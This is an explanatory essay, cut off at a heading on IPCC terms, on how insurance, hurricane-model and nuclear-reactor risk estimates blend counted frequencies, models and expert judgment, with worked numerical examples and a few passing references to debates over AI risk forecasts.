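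In a story actuaries like to tell, the head of the Insurance Company of North America asked his chief actuary, Laurence Longley-Cook, how likely it was that two airliners would collide in mid-air. On 6 January 1955 Longley-Cook replied that, other conditions being equal, the company could reasonably expect "anything from 0 to 4" such collisions in the next ten years. Goldman, who takes the reply from E. J. Moorhead's history of the North American actuarial profession, says that anyone who relied on frequencies alone would have answered zero, because no such collision had occurred. Jaffe (2013), in *Actuaries as Heroes*, tells the same story and credits Bayes' rule with solving a problem "without prior experience".

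In fact, there had been three collisions between two airline aircraft, in 1946, 1951 and 1953, according to the Civil Aeronautics Board's *Midair Collisions in U.S. Civil Aircraft 1938-1960*, compiled in January 1961. Two of them killed nobody, and the other killed three crew members on a training flight. The Board also lists 19 collisions from 1938 to 1954 involving at least one airline aircraft. No collision between two airliners had yet killed passengers.

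Three collisions in 17 years is a rate of about 1.8 per decade. If collisions happen at random at that rate, there is a 97% chance that a decade will bring between zero and four. Longley-Cook could have got his range by simple counting, so the story doesn't show that Bayesian methods succeeded where counting failed. Goldman says Longley-Cook used data on airline accidents generally, but neither Goldman nor Jaffe gives the calculation, so we can't tell how much of the answer was judgment. The story is a better example of the reference class problem, since the number of earlier cases was 0, 3 or 19 depending on what counted as a similar event.

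The forecast held up reasonably well. Two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in June 1956, killing 128 people, and another two collided over New York in December 1960, killing 134. Other conditions did not stay constant, though, since the Grand Canyon accident led to major changes in air traffic control, according to the FAA's *Lockheed L-1049 Super Constellation and Douglas DC-7*.

### What the American standard allows

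American actuaries have written rules on this in the Actuarial Standards Board's *Credibility Procedures* (2013), also known as Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 25, which took effect in May 2014. The Board's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) mentions revisions under way to several other standards, including the one on risk classification, but not to No. 25.

Under the standard, an actuary may use credibility to check whether a group's own record is good enough to use alone, or to blend that record with what the Board calls relevant experience. This is other data that the actuary judges helpful for predicting the quantity in question. It should resemble the group's own data in features such as the people covered and how often they claim. If it doesn't, and the actuary can't adjust it, the actuary should not use it. If no relevant data exist, the actuary should set the estimate by professional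 judgment, taking into account whatever record the group has.

The Board expects judgment in the weighting as well. It accepts that an actuary may sometimes give a record full, partial or zero credibility "without using a rigorous mathematical model". An appendix describes several mathematical methods, and the choice among them affects the estimate. In one, the actuary decides how many claims would deserve full credibility, then divides a smaller record's claims by that number and takes the square root to get its credibility, Z. If the actuary wants a 90% chance of being within 5% of the true rate, full credibility takes about 1,080 claims. Our haulage company has 20, so Z is 0.14 and the estimate is 0.0114. If the actuary accepts a 90% chance of being within 10%, full credibility takes about 270 claims, Z is 0.27 and the estimate is 0.0127.

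The standard permits a claims-only price, and also one in which an actuary has set the weight by experience and instinct. It shows what the profession accepts, but not how often actuaries do either. The disclosure rule is fairly loose, because it asks actuaries to disclose the credibility procedure they used only when their professional judgment is that they should. Unlike with most blended estimates, a reader can separate this one into its parts if the actuary discloses the company's rate, the class rate and Z, rather than only the result, 0.0125.

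### Large car and life insurers

Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that haulage companies and machine shops are the wrong test, because their example was car insurance and a large car insurer has far more claims. With 500,000 car-years of experience and K still at 3,000, Z is 0.994. If the outside information pointed to a rate 20% higher, it would raise the estimate by only about 0.1%, so a poor choice of K would make little difference.

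Mowbray had found something similar in 1914 for Massachusetts textile mills, which employed about 167,000 people. He calculated a 99% chance that random variation in the number of accidents would stay within 2.5%. Life insurance is an even clearer case in one respect, because insurers have to price by class. Whitney noted that they can't weigh a person's own record against the class's, because people die only once. The class can be huge, and a company with a million policyholders, of whom two in every thousand die each year, passes the threshold of 270 claims in under two months.

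The description "inductive" is nearly right for business like this. Almost all the information in the price comes from counting claims, and judgment is limited to choosing the class, which the 2024 critique concedes, and choosing the trend.

But more claims do not reduce the uncertainty in those two remaining choices in the same way. If the car insurer has seen 30,000 claims in its 500,000 car-years, random variation in that count is about 0.6%. If one actuary expects claims to rise by 3% a year and another expects 5%, their estimates differ by about 4% after two years, nearly seven times the random variation. Past claims can inform the choice between 3% and 5%, but the actuary still has to judge which past years resemble the ones ahead. Mayerson observed that actuaries are not usually surprised when accident rates and claim costs change from one year to the next.

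A large insurer also charges different prices by age, area and type of car, and Bailey wrote of rate-makers with thousands upon thousands of rates to revise. If the insurer divides its 500,000 car-years equally among 2,000 such groups, each has 250. With the same K, Z falls from 0.994 to 0.08, so each group's price depends mostly on information from outside the group. That information may well be other drivers' claims, so the price can still depend largely on frequencies. The actuary has to decide which other drivers' claims to use, and the Board tells actuaries to balance how alike the people in a group are against how much data the group contains.

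Car insurers can accept these judgments because they can check them against the next year's claims. If the assumed trend was too low, the company loses money and the actuary raises the rate.

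## How do insurers estimate catastrophes that their records barely contain?

A company that insures houses in Florida may have to wait decades to find out whether its rates were right, because severe hurricanes are rare. One hurricane can produce tens of thousands of claims in a day, but those claims count as a single event when estimating how often hurricanes strike. Actuaries therefore shouldn't give a large claims file the high credibility weight they would give it in car insurance.

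Suppose a storm that would cost an insurer $1 billion strikes once in 50 years on average, so the insurer needs to collect $20 million a year to cover it. There is a 67% chance that no such storm struck in the past 20 years, in which case an insurer that based its charge on average claims over that period would charge nothing for the storm. If one did strike, it would charge $50 million a year. Old losses also become less useful for estimating future ones as people build more houses on the coast. The insurer Travelers adjusted its past catastrophe losses for such social changes for many years, according to the essay *Catastrophe Models*, but this kind of adjustment can't make up for rare storms missing from the records.

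Hurricane Andrew, which struck Florida in 1992, and the 1994 Northridge earthquake in California led American actuaries to stop relying on claims averages for catastrophes. An appendix to the Actuarial Standards Board's *Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 38* (2021) says that the two disasters exposed the "severe inadequacy" of the traditional methods. Many actuaries switched to catastrophe models, which simulate rare events and estimate the losses. Insurers had already used such simulations to estimate how large a loss might be, but seldom to set rates.

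### From a simulated storm to a premium

A hurricane model simulates thousands of years of storms, works out what each would cost, and averages the results. The Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology's *Hurricane Standards Report of Activities* (2025) sets out what modellers must do at each step if they want Florida insurers to use their work.

The modeller first needs storms and their rates, which come mainly from more than a century of Atlantic hurricane records. But many stretches of coast have had few severe storms or none, so the modeller must decide how far a hurricane that hit one town should raise the rate for the next. The Commission also lets modellers adjust the record, for example to allow for a changing climate, if they can justify it. Earthquake modellers have other evidence. Verisk's *Modeling Fundamentals The Dynamic Nature of Science in Catastrophe Modeling*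 describes a California forecast that combines recorded earthquakes with satellite positioning data, physical models and traces of ancient earthquakes in sediment.

The next step is to calculate the wind at each house. This is mostly physics, with inputs such as the storm's central pressure and the distance from its centre to the strongest winds. Many models calculate the wind high above the ground and multiply it by an uncertain conversion factor to get the wind at the surface. In a demonstration the Commission published for category 3 hurricanes, the distance to the strongest winds accounted for about 44% of the uncertainty in losses, and the conversion factor for about 16%.

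A damage curve then gives the share of a building's value that a given wind would destroy. For this curve, the Commission requires modellers to blend insurers' claims data with engineering analysis, backed by tests or by inspections after storms. It lists engineering judgment as one possible basis for assumptions about features such as shutters and roof straps. It also tells modellers to use the insurer's meaning of damage, which can differ from an engineer's. An engineer might consider a house 55% damaged but structurally sound, while a claims adjuster treats it as a total loss because a local law requires owners to rebuild any house that is more than 50% damaged.

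The last step is to apply the policy terms, which is mostly arithmetic. Suppose a $300,000 house has a $6,000 deductible, the part of a loss that the owner pays. A moderate hurricane hits it once in 25 years and does 3% damage, and a severe one hits it once in 200 years and does 40% damage. The insurer pays $3,000 after the first and $114,000 after the second, so its expected cost is $120 + $570, or $690 a year. If the severe storm did 50% damage instead, the expected cost would be $840 a year.

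### Four scientists in Bermuda

In 2006 the modelling firm Risk Management Solutions (RMS) replaced the long-term storm rates in its American hurricane model with a five-year forecast. St. John (2010), in *Florida insurers rely on dubious storm model*, investigated how RMS arrived at that forecast. In October 2005, about six weeks after Hurricane Katrina, RMS brought the scientists Jim Elsner, Tom Knutson, Mark Saunders and Kerry Emanuel together in a Bermuda hotel room. According to St. John, all four belonged to a camp that thought hurricane activity was rising. RMS asked them how many more hurricanes would form between 2006 and 2010, how many would reach land, how many would reach the Caribbean, and how long the trend would last.

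The four gave different estimates, all above the historical average, and RMS took the mean. The expected number of major hurricanes (category 3 or higher) striking the United States rose from 0.63 to 0.90 a year, a 43% increase. If the severe storm in the house example became 43% more frequent, the insurer's expected cost would rise from $690 to about $934 a year.

Elsner wanted to discuss where the storms would go, because his research suggested that activity would shift north towards the Carolinas. He told St. John that the facilitator had said there was no time. RMS then assigned most of the increase to Florida. The Royal Gazette reported that another newspaper, the Tribune, had also found that RMS added its own regional projections to the experts' view. A Florida homeowner's modelled risk therefore depended on the judgment of RMS's staff as well as the panel's.

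RMS had a reasonable case for departing from the long-term average. In Claims Journal's *RMS Defends ‘Near Term’ Hurricane Model, Denies Collusion* (2007), an RMS vice president said researchers widely agreed that hurricane activity had been higher since 1995 and would stay high for at least another ten years. If so, the full record was the wrong reference class. But there had been too few seasons since 1995 to estimate a new rate reliably. Over 11 seasons, the old rate implies about 7 major landfalls and the new one about 10, and random variation of 3 either way would be normal. RMS therefore needed other information, and asking scientists was a sensible way to get it.

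The procedure was much weaker than the case for having one. RMS suggested that it had held a formal, structured debate, but Elsner told St. John, "We were just winging it." By 2010, two of the four experts no longer supported the estimates. One of them, Emanuel, questioned whether anyone could credibly predict major hurricanes over five years. But Knutson said he would give RMS the same assessment again.

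### What the new rates did

RMS estimated that the change would raise modelled losses by 40% on the Gulf Coast and 25% to 30% in other regions, according to a press report reproduced in Iconic Midwest's *Another Global Warming Danger* (2007). The Consumer Federation of America put the increase at up to 90% in some areas, counting similar projections by other firms, according to Claims Journal's *RMS Withdraws Five-Year Hurricane Model from Florida* (2007).

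The rates affected prices before RMS released the finished model in May 2006. In December 2005 the rating agency A.M. Best announced that it would use the five-year model to test whether insurers could survive two very large hurricanes in a row. St. John reports that the industry would have needed another $82 billion to pass. By January at least six reinsurers, which insure insurers, were pricing contracts with the new numbers.

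According to Insurance Journal (2006), consumer groups said insurers had broken a promise, made when they first introduced catastrophe models, to base premiums on long-term data. RMS submitted the five-year model to the Florida Commission in 2007 but withdrew it after learning that the reviewers planned to reject it. In their draft report, the reviewers said the change failed tests of credibility and bias, and questioned how RMS had picked its scientists and why there were so few. Hemant Shah, RMS's chief executive, accused Florida of suppressing a credible view of risk to keep insurance affordable.

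RMS tried a more formal procedure in October 2008. It gave seven experts 30 tiddlywinks each to distribute among 39 forecasting models, according to how much they trusted each one, and weighted the forecasts accordingly. The expected rate of major landfalls fell from 0.90 to 0.80, or 11%. St. John describes this as a one-third drop in risk, but only the excess over the long-term average fell by about a third. One of the seven, the political scientist Roger Pielke, then ranked the 39 models at random and got nearly the same result. This suggests that the experts' weighting contributed little and that the forecast depended mainly on which models were on the list. Pielke thought that list was biased upwards.

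The 2006 forecast implied at least 11 hurricane landfalls in the United States by the end of 2010, most of them in Florida. Four came, and none hit Florida. RMS replied, correctly, that one quiet five-year period did not disprove its results. If hurricanes strike at random with an average of 11 in five years, the chance of four or fewer is about 1.5%. With an average of 8, the chance is still only about 10%. The outcome is strong evidence against the higher rate, but four landfalls would be unusually few under the lower rate too.

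In January 2010 the consultancy Karen Clark & Company concluded that near-term projections were not credible enough for pricing or for setting solvency standards (quoted in Pielke 2010). Clark had founded AIR Worldwide, a competitor of RMS, so she was not a neutral judge. AIR had also produced a five-year version of its model, but warned clients that it considered only the long-term version credible.

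Some critics doubt that better science would have settled the argument. In *The Truthiness about Hurricane Catastrophe Models* (2017), Weinkle and Pielke question the assumption that research can measure a single true risk that should determine the price of insurance. Weinkle had earlier complained in *The Prediction Racket* (2013), a dissertation Pielke supervised, that Florida's rate-setters turned to models to reduce uncertainty and ended up describing more and more risk.

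### How Florida reviews a model now

Florida's legislature created the Commission in 1995. It has twelve seats, for officials, actuaries and academics in fields such as statistics and meteorology. Five were vacant in November 2025, including the meteorologist's and the statistician's. The Commission also relies on a Professional Team of eleven specialists, who inspect each model at the modeller's offices.

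To seek approval from the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology, a modeller submits a public document showing how its model meets each standard. The model must pass all six groups of standards, which cover general requirements, meteorology, statistics, building damage, actuarial methods and computing. After an inspection, the Commission discusses trade secrets in a closed meeting and then votes in public. The Commission's *Professional Team Report* (2025) records a four-day visit in March 2025 to Moody's, which now owns the RMS model. *Moody's releases Version 25 of North Atlantic Hurricane Models for insurance applications* (Mixides, 2025) reports that the Commission approved the new version that June.

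Six organisations have models that passed the Commission's 2023 standards. The Commission adopted its current standards in October 2025 but will not vote on models under them until mid-2027. Once the Commission accepts a model, a Florida insurer may use it to justify residential rates but may not adjust it. Acceptance does not prove that the model's forecasts are right. The Commission defines an accurate model as one that meets its standards, and says that accuracy does not necessarily mean matching known facts exactly.

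The current standards allow a modeller to depart from the historical storm rates. But the modeller must justify any climate adjustment with current scientific and technical literature, and must plot the landfall rates with and without it. An unpublished average of four scientists' opinions would probably not be sufficient justification.

### What an actuary has to check

*The Use of Catastrophe Model Results by Actuaries* (Actuaries Institute, 2015) notes that most actuaries are not experts in catastrophe modelling and have to rely on other people's work. Under Standard No. 38, whose current version took effect in December 2021, American actuaries who do so should consider whether the model's developers are experts, whether other experts have reviewed the model, and whether experts disagree about anything that could materially affect the result. They should also understand the model's basic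 components and judge whether the historical data behind it represent the range of reasonably expected outcomes.

The actuary must then check the output, for instance against past events or another model, and use professional judgment to decide whether it needs adjusting. Florida law overrides the actuary's freedom to make that decision. The actuary's report should disclose the model, how the actuary validated it, any adjustments, and how far the actuary relied on experts in evaluating it. The standard doesn't require the report to break down how much expert judgment went into the model itself, and it exempts confidential information.

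These checks are harder for terrorism, which the standard also covers. Engineers can calculate what a bomb would do to a building, but large attacks are too rare to give a reliable rate, and attackers change their targets in response to security. Modellers therefore depend heavily on specialists' opinions about who might attack, where and how often, so comparing two models may amount to comparing two sets of opinions.

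Verisk's *About Catastrophe Models* lists cyber attacks among the dangers these models cover. Insurers can count claims from individual break-ins, but they can learn little from them about how often one attack or software fault will hit thousands of customers at once.

### Could anyone see the judgment in the premium?

A catastrophe model multiplies its inputs, so it has no equivalent of a credibility weight to show how much of its result comes from judgment. In the house example, the $570 cannot be divided into a share from the storm rate and a share from the damage curve. One can only replace an input and see how the result changes. A company that ran its portfolio with both the long-term and the five-year rates could have measured what the Bermuda panel added, which for that house is $244 a year.

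Homeowners and regulators had a much harder time finding this out. State Farm added a $1.5 billion "frequency adjustment" to its potential hurricane losses, which led it to buy more reinsurance and raise its Florida rates by 47%. St. John reports that Florida's regulators learned of the calculation about two years later. Allstate raised its long-term model's loss estimates by 41% for a "climate cycle" and mentioned this only briefly in a 4,000-page rate request. The Commission could reject the five-year model for rate filings, but the model still affected Florida premiums through the price of reinsurance.

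Florida's public submissions are now more helpful because they list modelled landfall rates beside those calculated from the storm record, and the percentage by which each change since the last accepted version altered modelled losses. Modellers can still keep some detailed damage figures secret. The published comparisons also divide the model into components such as wind and damage, each of which can combine data, physics and judgment.

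## What goes into the accident probability of a nuclear or chemical plant?

Hurricane modellers have more than a century of storms to start from. Reactor engineers in the early 1970s had only about 200 reactor-years (one reactor-year is one reactor running for one year) of commercial operation in the kind of plant they were studying, with no meltdowns. That record ruled out very little, because even if every reactor had a 1.5% chance of melting down each year, there would have been a 5% chance of seeing no meltdown in 200 reactor-years.

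In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission, which regulated American reactors before the NRC, recruited the nuclear engineer Norman Rasmussen to estimate the risk anyway. According to Wellock's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, Rasmussen proposed to calculate the probabilities of countless chains of component failures and add them up. The work took 60 people three years and cost about $4 million. The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400, put the chance of a meltdown at about one in 20,000 per reactor-year. That is 300 times lower than 1.5%, so the record of meltdowns could provide almost none of the support for it.

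### Where the failure rates came from

Rasmussen's team used event trees, which work forward from a fault, and fault trees, which work back from a failure. Both methods already existed, but the team applied them to failures that engineers had usually left out. According to the first appendix of NRC's *Reactor Safety Study*, engineers doing a conventional analysis specified enough backup equipment to guarantee a minimum level of protection and did not consider total failure any further. Rasmussen's team treated every failure as possible and gave it a probability.

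The trees supply only the logic, so the team also needed to know how often pumps stop, valves stick and diesel generators fail to start. It explained how it chose these figures in the NRC's *Failure Data, Appendix III to Reactor Safety Study* (1975). The team collected data from the Navy, the Air Force, NASA, general industry and nuclear plants, and the figures mostly agreed to within a factor of 10 to 100. For each type of component, analysts plotted the figures, decided how much weight to give each, and chose a range that covered about 90% of the points. They based these decisions on their own experience with reliability and nuclear plants.

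The team then rounded both ends of each range to 1 or 3 times a power of ten, and assumed that the true rate followed a log-normal distribution, which is a bell curve on a scale where each step multiplies the rate by ten. For an emergency diesel generator failing to start, the range was 1 in 100 attempts to 1 in 10. The middle of that range on this scale is about 3 in 100.

Diesels can also fail after they start. The industrial sources gave rates between 1 failure in 10,000 running hours and 1 in 1,000, but the team's range for emergency use was 3 in 10,000 to 3 in 100. Its upper end is 30 times the worst industrial figure. The team preferred nuclear records where it had them, so the increase may come as much from those records as from opinion. The team chose a lower rate for instruments, setting the upper end of its range at 1 failure in 100,000 hours although a chemical industry figure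 implied 6. Other figures came from equipment in hot liquid sodium, which the reactors under study did not use.

Even the nuclear records needed some estimation. The team took reports from the 17 plants that had operated throughout 1972 and reduced about 700 failures and anomalies to 303 that mattered for safety. Of these, 24 (about 8%) involved pumps. To calculate a failure rate, the team had to divide by the number of pumps and the hours in a year, but nobody had counted the pumps, so it estimated how many an average plant had. An estimate of 20 would give about 8 failures per million pump-hours, which the team would round to 10, while an estimate of 40 would give about 4, which it would round to 3.

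The team also sorted the 1972 failures into independent ones and ones where a single cause disabled several parts, and put roughly 10% in the second group. In one case, all four sensors that warn of low water in a reactor were out of adjustment, and the same person had calibrated them all. An analyst who multiplied four separate failure probabilities would have thought this practically impossible. The team admitted that its categories overlapped and that it had used judgment to assign the doubtful cases.

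### One accident, step by step

In a boiling-water reactor, a meltdown can begin with a disturbance that requires a rapid shutdown, called a scram, in which control rods move into the core to stop the chain reaction. If the rods don't move, the reactor may produce more heat than the cooling systems can remove.

*Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978), which the NRC commissioned after a long controversy over Rasmussen's work, gives enough figures to estimate roughly how much this route adds to the total. The figures imply that Rasmussen's team put the chance of a failed scram at about 1.3 in 100,000. NRC staff assumed six significant disturbances a year, and multiplying the two gives about 8 failed scrams per 100,000 reactor-years. The reactor the team studied also had a device that automatically stopped certain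 pumps, which reduced the calculated chance of a meltdown after a failed scram by a factor of ten. If every failed scram would otherwise melt the core, this route causes 0.8 meltdowns per 100,000 reactor-years, or about a sixth of the total of 5.

NRC staff later estimated the chance of a failed scram from experience. Their data contained one failure in 659 reactor-years of American and foreign operation, a scram system found out of order during a test in Germany. With monthly tests, such a fault would go unnoticed for about two weeks on average, so the chance of a scram system being out of order when needed is 1/659 × 2/52, or about 6 in 100,000. Replacing the earlier estimate with this figure raises the contribution of failed scrams from 0.8 to 3.5 meltdowns per 100,000 reactor-years, and the total from 5 to 7.7, or about one meltdown in 13,000 reactor-years. But the new figure is a frequency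 estimate from a single event, which is also consistent with a rate several times higher or many times lower.

The choice of reactor matters more. Rasmussen's team studied two reactors in detail and extended the results to 98 others. Lewis and colleagues pointed out that many reactors lacked the automatic pump device in 1975. In a boiling-water reactor without it, failed emergency shutdowns alone would cause 8 meltdowns per 100,000 reactor-years, more than the published average for all causes combined.

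### A guess about which model is right

A calculation of the chance that three particular neighbouring control rods would all fail to move shows how a guess can end up inside a model. The failure rate for a single rod came from experiment, and the figures in the review imply that it was about one in 10,000 tries. If the rods fail independently, all three fail once in a trillion tries, but if all three fail in 1% of the cases where one does, they fail once in a million tries.

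The team didn't know which model was closer to the truth, so it treated the two answers as equally far from the median of a log-normal curve and took the square root of their product, which is one in a billion. The ordinary average of the two answers is one in two million, about 500 times higher. The rod data give no reason to prefer one kind of average over the other.

Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind". They thought the lower answer was absurdly low, and that the team had no reason to treat the two answers as equally far from the truth. They would have preferred upper and lower bounds with no single number. They did not object to weighting models in general. In principle, an analyst can list every possible model, multiply the accident probability in each by the probability that the model is right, and add the results. But they said the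 probability that a model is right cannot be calculated and requires a subjective judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor made nearly the same point in 2024 about models of AI risk. Lewis and colleagues thought that people with experience of a system could make this judgment reasonably well.

### What the 1978 review accepted

The physicist Harold Lewis chaired the group, and its six other members included past critics and defenders of the study. They found the combination of fault trees and event trees sound and wanted the NRC to use it more widely. They also called judgment estimates "necessary and appropriate", because without them the study team could not have reached any quantitative conclusion about failures. Their example of successful judgment was horse racing, where the final odds agree remarkably well with the results over the long run.

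Nobody gets constant feedback about meltdowns, though, as a racing crowd does about races. The reviewers answered that engineers had judged individual steps, such as how a certain type of valve behaves, and had often seen similar events, and that nobody on Rasmussen's team had guessed the probability of a meltdown itself. This is an important difference from the AI extinction forecasts, where a forecaster may state the final probability directly. The reviewers were more worried about steps that nobody had experienced, such as the steel vessel around the core bursting, and wanted the NRC to be extra cautious with results that depended heavily on such a step.

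The reviewers described the problem in terms very similar to the 2024 typology. They found that the only direct data were the absence of meltdowns, which sets an upper limit on the probability, and that the plant was too complex for a complete theoretical calculation. That left simplified models, engineering opinion and "in the last resort, subjective judgments". They also complained that the team had taken too little care to label which numbers were subjective probabilities, which were experimental and which came from models. So by 1978 a group advising a regulator had distinguished the three sources and asked for them to be labelled, but it had not asked anyone to avoid combining them in one number.

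### What it faulted

The team had claimed that its probabilities were accurate to within a factor of five in either direction. Lewis and colleagues were sure that five was too small but couldn't say what the right factor was. They also couldn't tell whether the team's figure of one in 20,000 was too high or too low. The team had probably underestimated failures with a common cause, which lowered the figure, but it had also given operators no credit for improvising, as they did during a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, which raised it. An interviewer on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* asked Lewis whether the findings might be right without anyone being able to measure that, and he agreed.

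Some of the methods were wrong. To smooth the results, the team increased the probability of each category of radioactive release by 10% of the probability of the categories next to it. If one category has a probability of 1 in 10 million and its neighbour has a probability of 1 in 100,000, smoothing adds 1 in a million to the first, making the estimate eleven times as high. The reviewers noted that smoothing raised the calculated risk, and that there would have been an outcry if it had lowered the risk.

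Elsewhere, the team inferred too much from very few observations. For the Browns Ferry fire, it needed the chance that a valve would still work after a given time in the fire. It knew the approximate time at which several valves had failed, and used an exponential curve with that single time as its average. The curve looks like a result from data, but the team assumed its shape. The reviewers thought that most such choices would not change the answers wildly, provided that analysts estimated and reported the added uncertainty.

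The utilities' research organisation, the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), had also reviewed the study. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argues that the study's numbers could be too optimistic by a factor of less than four, but were probably quite pessimistic. Both groups had looked at much the same issues and agreed on most of them. The disagreement about the direction of the error supports the reviewers' view that the published range was too narrow.

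### Handbook numbers

Later analysts could look up many of their inputs. IEEE Standard 500, a collection of failure rates for nuclear plant equipment, took some of its figures from a Delphi survey of specialists. Swain and Guttmann's 1983 handbook tabulates the probabilities of human errors, such as choosing the wrong switch. For chemical plants, the Dutch "Purple Book" lists generic failure frequencies for equipment such as tanks and pipes. An analyst who copies a figure from a table may treat it as a frequency estimate, even if it began as a specialist's judgment.

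The size of an accident rate can suggest whether it came from counting accidents. Suppose a chemical company uses a rate of one burst per million vessel-years for its pressure tanks. To find that rate by counting, someone would need records covering several million vessel-years for tanks similar to the company's own. Records of 100,000 such tanks over 30 years, for example, would be expected to show about three bursts. If no such records exist, the figure must depend on extrapolation, a model or judgment.

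The calculated chance of a fire depends directly on which burst rate is used. If a site has 20 tanks, each with a burst rate of 1 in a million per year, and one burst in ten would ignite, the calculated chance of a fire is 2 in a million per year. A handbook with a burst rate five times higher would make it 10 in a million for the same site.

### Updating a rate that nobody has observed

Engineers now commonly use Bayes' theorem to combine a generic rate with a plant's own record. The NRC noted in 1975 that its failure ranges could serve as priors, although Rasmussen's team did not treat them that way in its calculation.

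The gamma distribution is a convenient prior for the rate of events that happen at random over time. Its two parameters act like an imaginary record of a number of events (the shape) and a length of time. Suppose an analyst's prior for an accident is equivalent to half an event in 500 reactor-years. Its mean is 0.5/500, or 0.001 per reactor-year. If the next 1,000 reactor-years bring no accident, the analyst adds this real record to the imaginary one, which gives half an event in 1,500 reactor-years. The updated mean is 0.5/1,500, or about 0.00033 per reactor-year.

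With no events in 1,000 years, the raw frequency is zero, which is not a credible estimate of the rate. A purely statistical analysis can also give a 95% upper bound, which is about 0.003 per year here because a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of producing no events. The updated mean, an average over the rates that the analyst still considers possible, is about nine times lower than this bound. An engineer who needs a single number for a fault tree will usually want the mean.

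This is the actuaries' credibility formula again. The real record gets a weight of 1,000/1,500, or two thirds, and the prior gets one third. Two thirds of zero plus one third of 0.001 is 0.00033. So with no events in the record, the whole estimate comes from the prior, and the record only determines how much to reduce that prior.

The prior in this example is very broad, with a 90% chance that the true rate lies between about 4 in a million and 4 in a thousand. The resulting estimate still depends on where the analyst centres the prior, as the table shows for three priors that each carry as much weight as half an observed event.

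| Length of the imaginary record | Prior mean per year | After 1,000 reactor-years with no events | After 100,000 reactor-years with 30 events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 reactor-years | 0.01 | 0.00048 | 0.00030 |
| 500 reactor-years | 0.001 | 0.00033 | 0.00030 |
| 5,000 reactor-years | 0.0001 | 0.00008 | 0.00029 |

The priors differ by a factor of 100. After 1,000 years without an accident, the estimates still differ by a factor of about six. They converge only with a far longer record that includes accidents, which for a nuclear reactor would mean meltdowns.

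Failure probabilities are much easier to estimate for components. If an analyst uses the 1975 range for diesels as a prior, it carries the same weight as about 1.5 failures in 37 attempts to start, with a mean of 4%. A plant that tests a diesel every month for ten years makes 120 attempts. If one of them fails, the updated estimate is about 2.5 failures in 157 attempts, or 1.6%. Most of the weight is now on the plant's own record, so the judgment behind the original range hardly matters.

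### Learning from near misses

Analysts can also learn about meltdowns from events that could have led to one but didn't, which engineers call accident precursors. They take the faults that occurred as given and use an event tree to calculate the chance that the remaining safeguards would have failed too. Suppose a plant loses its main cooling and one of two backup systems doesn't start, but the second one works. If the second backup fails one time in 100, the event had a 1% chance of becoming a meltdown.

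The reviewers had asked in 1978 for this kind of analysis of precursors as they appeared. *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*, by the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), an advocacy group that monitors nuclear safety, describes a large one that the NRC published in June 1982. Analysts screened 19,400 plant reports of events between 1969 and 1979. They selected 529 for detailed review, identified 169 as precursors and considered 52 of these significant. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania ranked first, with a probability of 100%, because the core did melt. The Browns Ferry fire ranked second.

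An analyst can estimate the meltdown rate by adding up each near miss's probability of becoming a meltdown and dividing by the number of reactor-years. Suppose that in 400 reactor-years there are 20 near misses with a 1% chance of a meltdown and 30 with a 0.1% chance. The probabilities add up to 0.23, so the estimated rate is about one meltdown per 1,700 reactor-years. An actual meltdown in the same period would add 1 to the sum, more than all 50 near misses combined, and raise the estimate to about one per 325 reactor-years.

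Precursors give analysts many more events to count, but the weight of each event depends on a model. If the second backup in the example is likely to fail for the same reason as the first, the right figure might be 10% rather than 1%, and the near miss should get ten times the weight. Plants also repair the faults they discover, so a sum over past events may overstate the future danger. Checking whether the predicted rates matched the accidents that followed requires a longer record.

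### The engineers' defence

Engineers can concede that an accident probability blends frequency, model and judgment estimates and still defend it. A fault tree shows where each number enters, so a critic can object to one number without rejecting the rest, and an engineer can replace it when better data arrive. The diesel shows how this can work, as does the largest contributor to meltdowns in Rasmussen's pressurised-water reactor, a problem with valves meant to let water flow only one way. By the time Lewis and colleagues reported, the problem had already been dealt with at the reactors that had it.

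Reviewers of the 1975 study called it inscrutable and said it was very difficult to follow any calculation through the report. Being able to inspect a blended estimate in principle gives outsiders little protection if the report doesn't show how it was calculated. Some parts of the blend are also hard to replace with test results. Testing diesel generators one at a time reveals little about how often one cause will disable several at once, and no amount of testing will show how operators behave in an accident that has never happened.

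Nobody can inspect an accident sequence that the analysts never thought of, either. The reviewers agreed that no fault tree can be complete in the mathematical sense, but disagreed about how much that mattered. Some reasoned that nobody had found a new sequence that would double or triple the total accident probability in the three years since publication, so the missing ones probably raised it by a small factor at most. Others had a "nagging uncertainty" that something would turn up. One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that anyone could use the method to show with high confidence that meltdowns were much rarer than the operating record alone could prove.

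The reviewers therefore recommended that the NRC generally avoid using the method to estimate absolute probabilities unless it had adequate data and could quantify the uncertainty. They had more confidence in comparisons between accident sequences, and wanted the agency to use these to set its priorities for research and inspection. In its response, the NRC (1979) supported extended use of probabilistic risk assessment in regulatory decisions. The NRC later said that it combines numerical probabilities with qualitative engineering judgment when it regulates.

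A comparison of two accident probabilities can be more reliable than either probability alone. NRC's *The Probability of Intersystem LOCA*, a study of leaks between high-pressure and low-pressure pipes, offers its numbers as a guide to which actions would reduce the risk, not as absolute requirements. Suppose two one-way valves in a row each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in a year, and nobody notices until both have failed. Over 40 years, the chance that both fail is about (40/1,000)², or 1,600 in a million. If engineers test the valves every year and replace any that have failed, the chance is only 1 in a million each year, or 40 in a million over the whole period, so testing makes the accident 40 times less likely. If the true failure rate is 1 in 10,000, both answers fall by a factor of 100, but the ratio between them stays the same. The comparison assumes that the valves fail independently.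 If one manufacturing defect can break both within the same year, an annual test will help much less.

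## What lies behind the word "likely" in a climate assessment?

The 1978 reviewers of the reactor study wanted to know which of its numbers came from experiments, which from models and which from opinion. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research for governments, labels its findings by how sure its authors are rather than by where the numbers came from. It uses a fixed set of terms, so that "likely" should mean the same thing in a chapter on rainfall as in one on glaciers.

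### Likelihood and confidence

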